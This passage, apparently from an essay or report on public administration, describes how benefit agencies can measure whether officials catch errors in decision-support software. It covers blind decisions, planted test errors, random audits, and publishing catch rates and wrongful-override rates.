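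An official who records her own judgment before she sees the output cannot simply adopt the system's answer. This takes longer because she has to work through the whole claim, and the Colorado cases suggest that advice may do less good if it arrives after she has made up her mind. A benefit office could hide the recommendation in a random 5% of files to get a regular supply of independent decisions to compare with the software's. Officials would also keep some practice in deciding without it.

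An agency can measure officials' attention directly by planting errors. It inserts a few outputs it knows to be wrong among the real ones, checks whether officials correct them, and removes them before any claimant is affected. Airport security similarly uses software to add images of fake weapons to X-rays of luggage. Officials may also check more carefully if they know that the next file could be a test. The agency needs to plant enough errors for the results to be useful. If officials catch half of 30 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be from about 32% to 68%. If they catch half of 100, the range narrows to about 40% to 60%. The planted errors must also resemble real ones, because an official who spots an absurd wage may still miss one that is wrong but believable.

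An audit of real decisions avoids that difficulty. Suppose the housing office handles 10,000 claims and officials override 60 of the software's outputs. Auditors recheck all 60 and find that 30 corrected an error and 30 changed a correct output. They also draw 1,000 of the 9,940 unchanged decisions at random and find that 27 are wrong, which implies about 268 errors among all the unchanged decisions. The officials' catch rate is then:

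30 ÷ (30 + 268) ≈ 10%

Because the auditors found only 27 errors in the sample, the true rate could reasonably be between about 7% and 14%. That range is precise enough to show that the officials miss most errors. The auditors should work from the original evidence without seeing the output or the official's decision, since the software could influence them too. They also need information from outside the file, or they will repeat any mistake in the records. In the cleaner's case, they could contact her employer.

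The agency could then publish the result every year, separately for each type of claim and for errors in the claimant's favour and against her. Publication would give managers a reason to care about checking, which targets for speed or savings do not. It could also lead them to push officials to override more often, because rejecting every output would catch every error. The agency should therefore publish, alongside the catch rate, the share of correct outputs that officials wrongly changed, which in this example is 30 out of about 9,700, or 0.3%.
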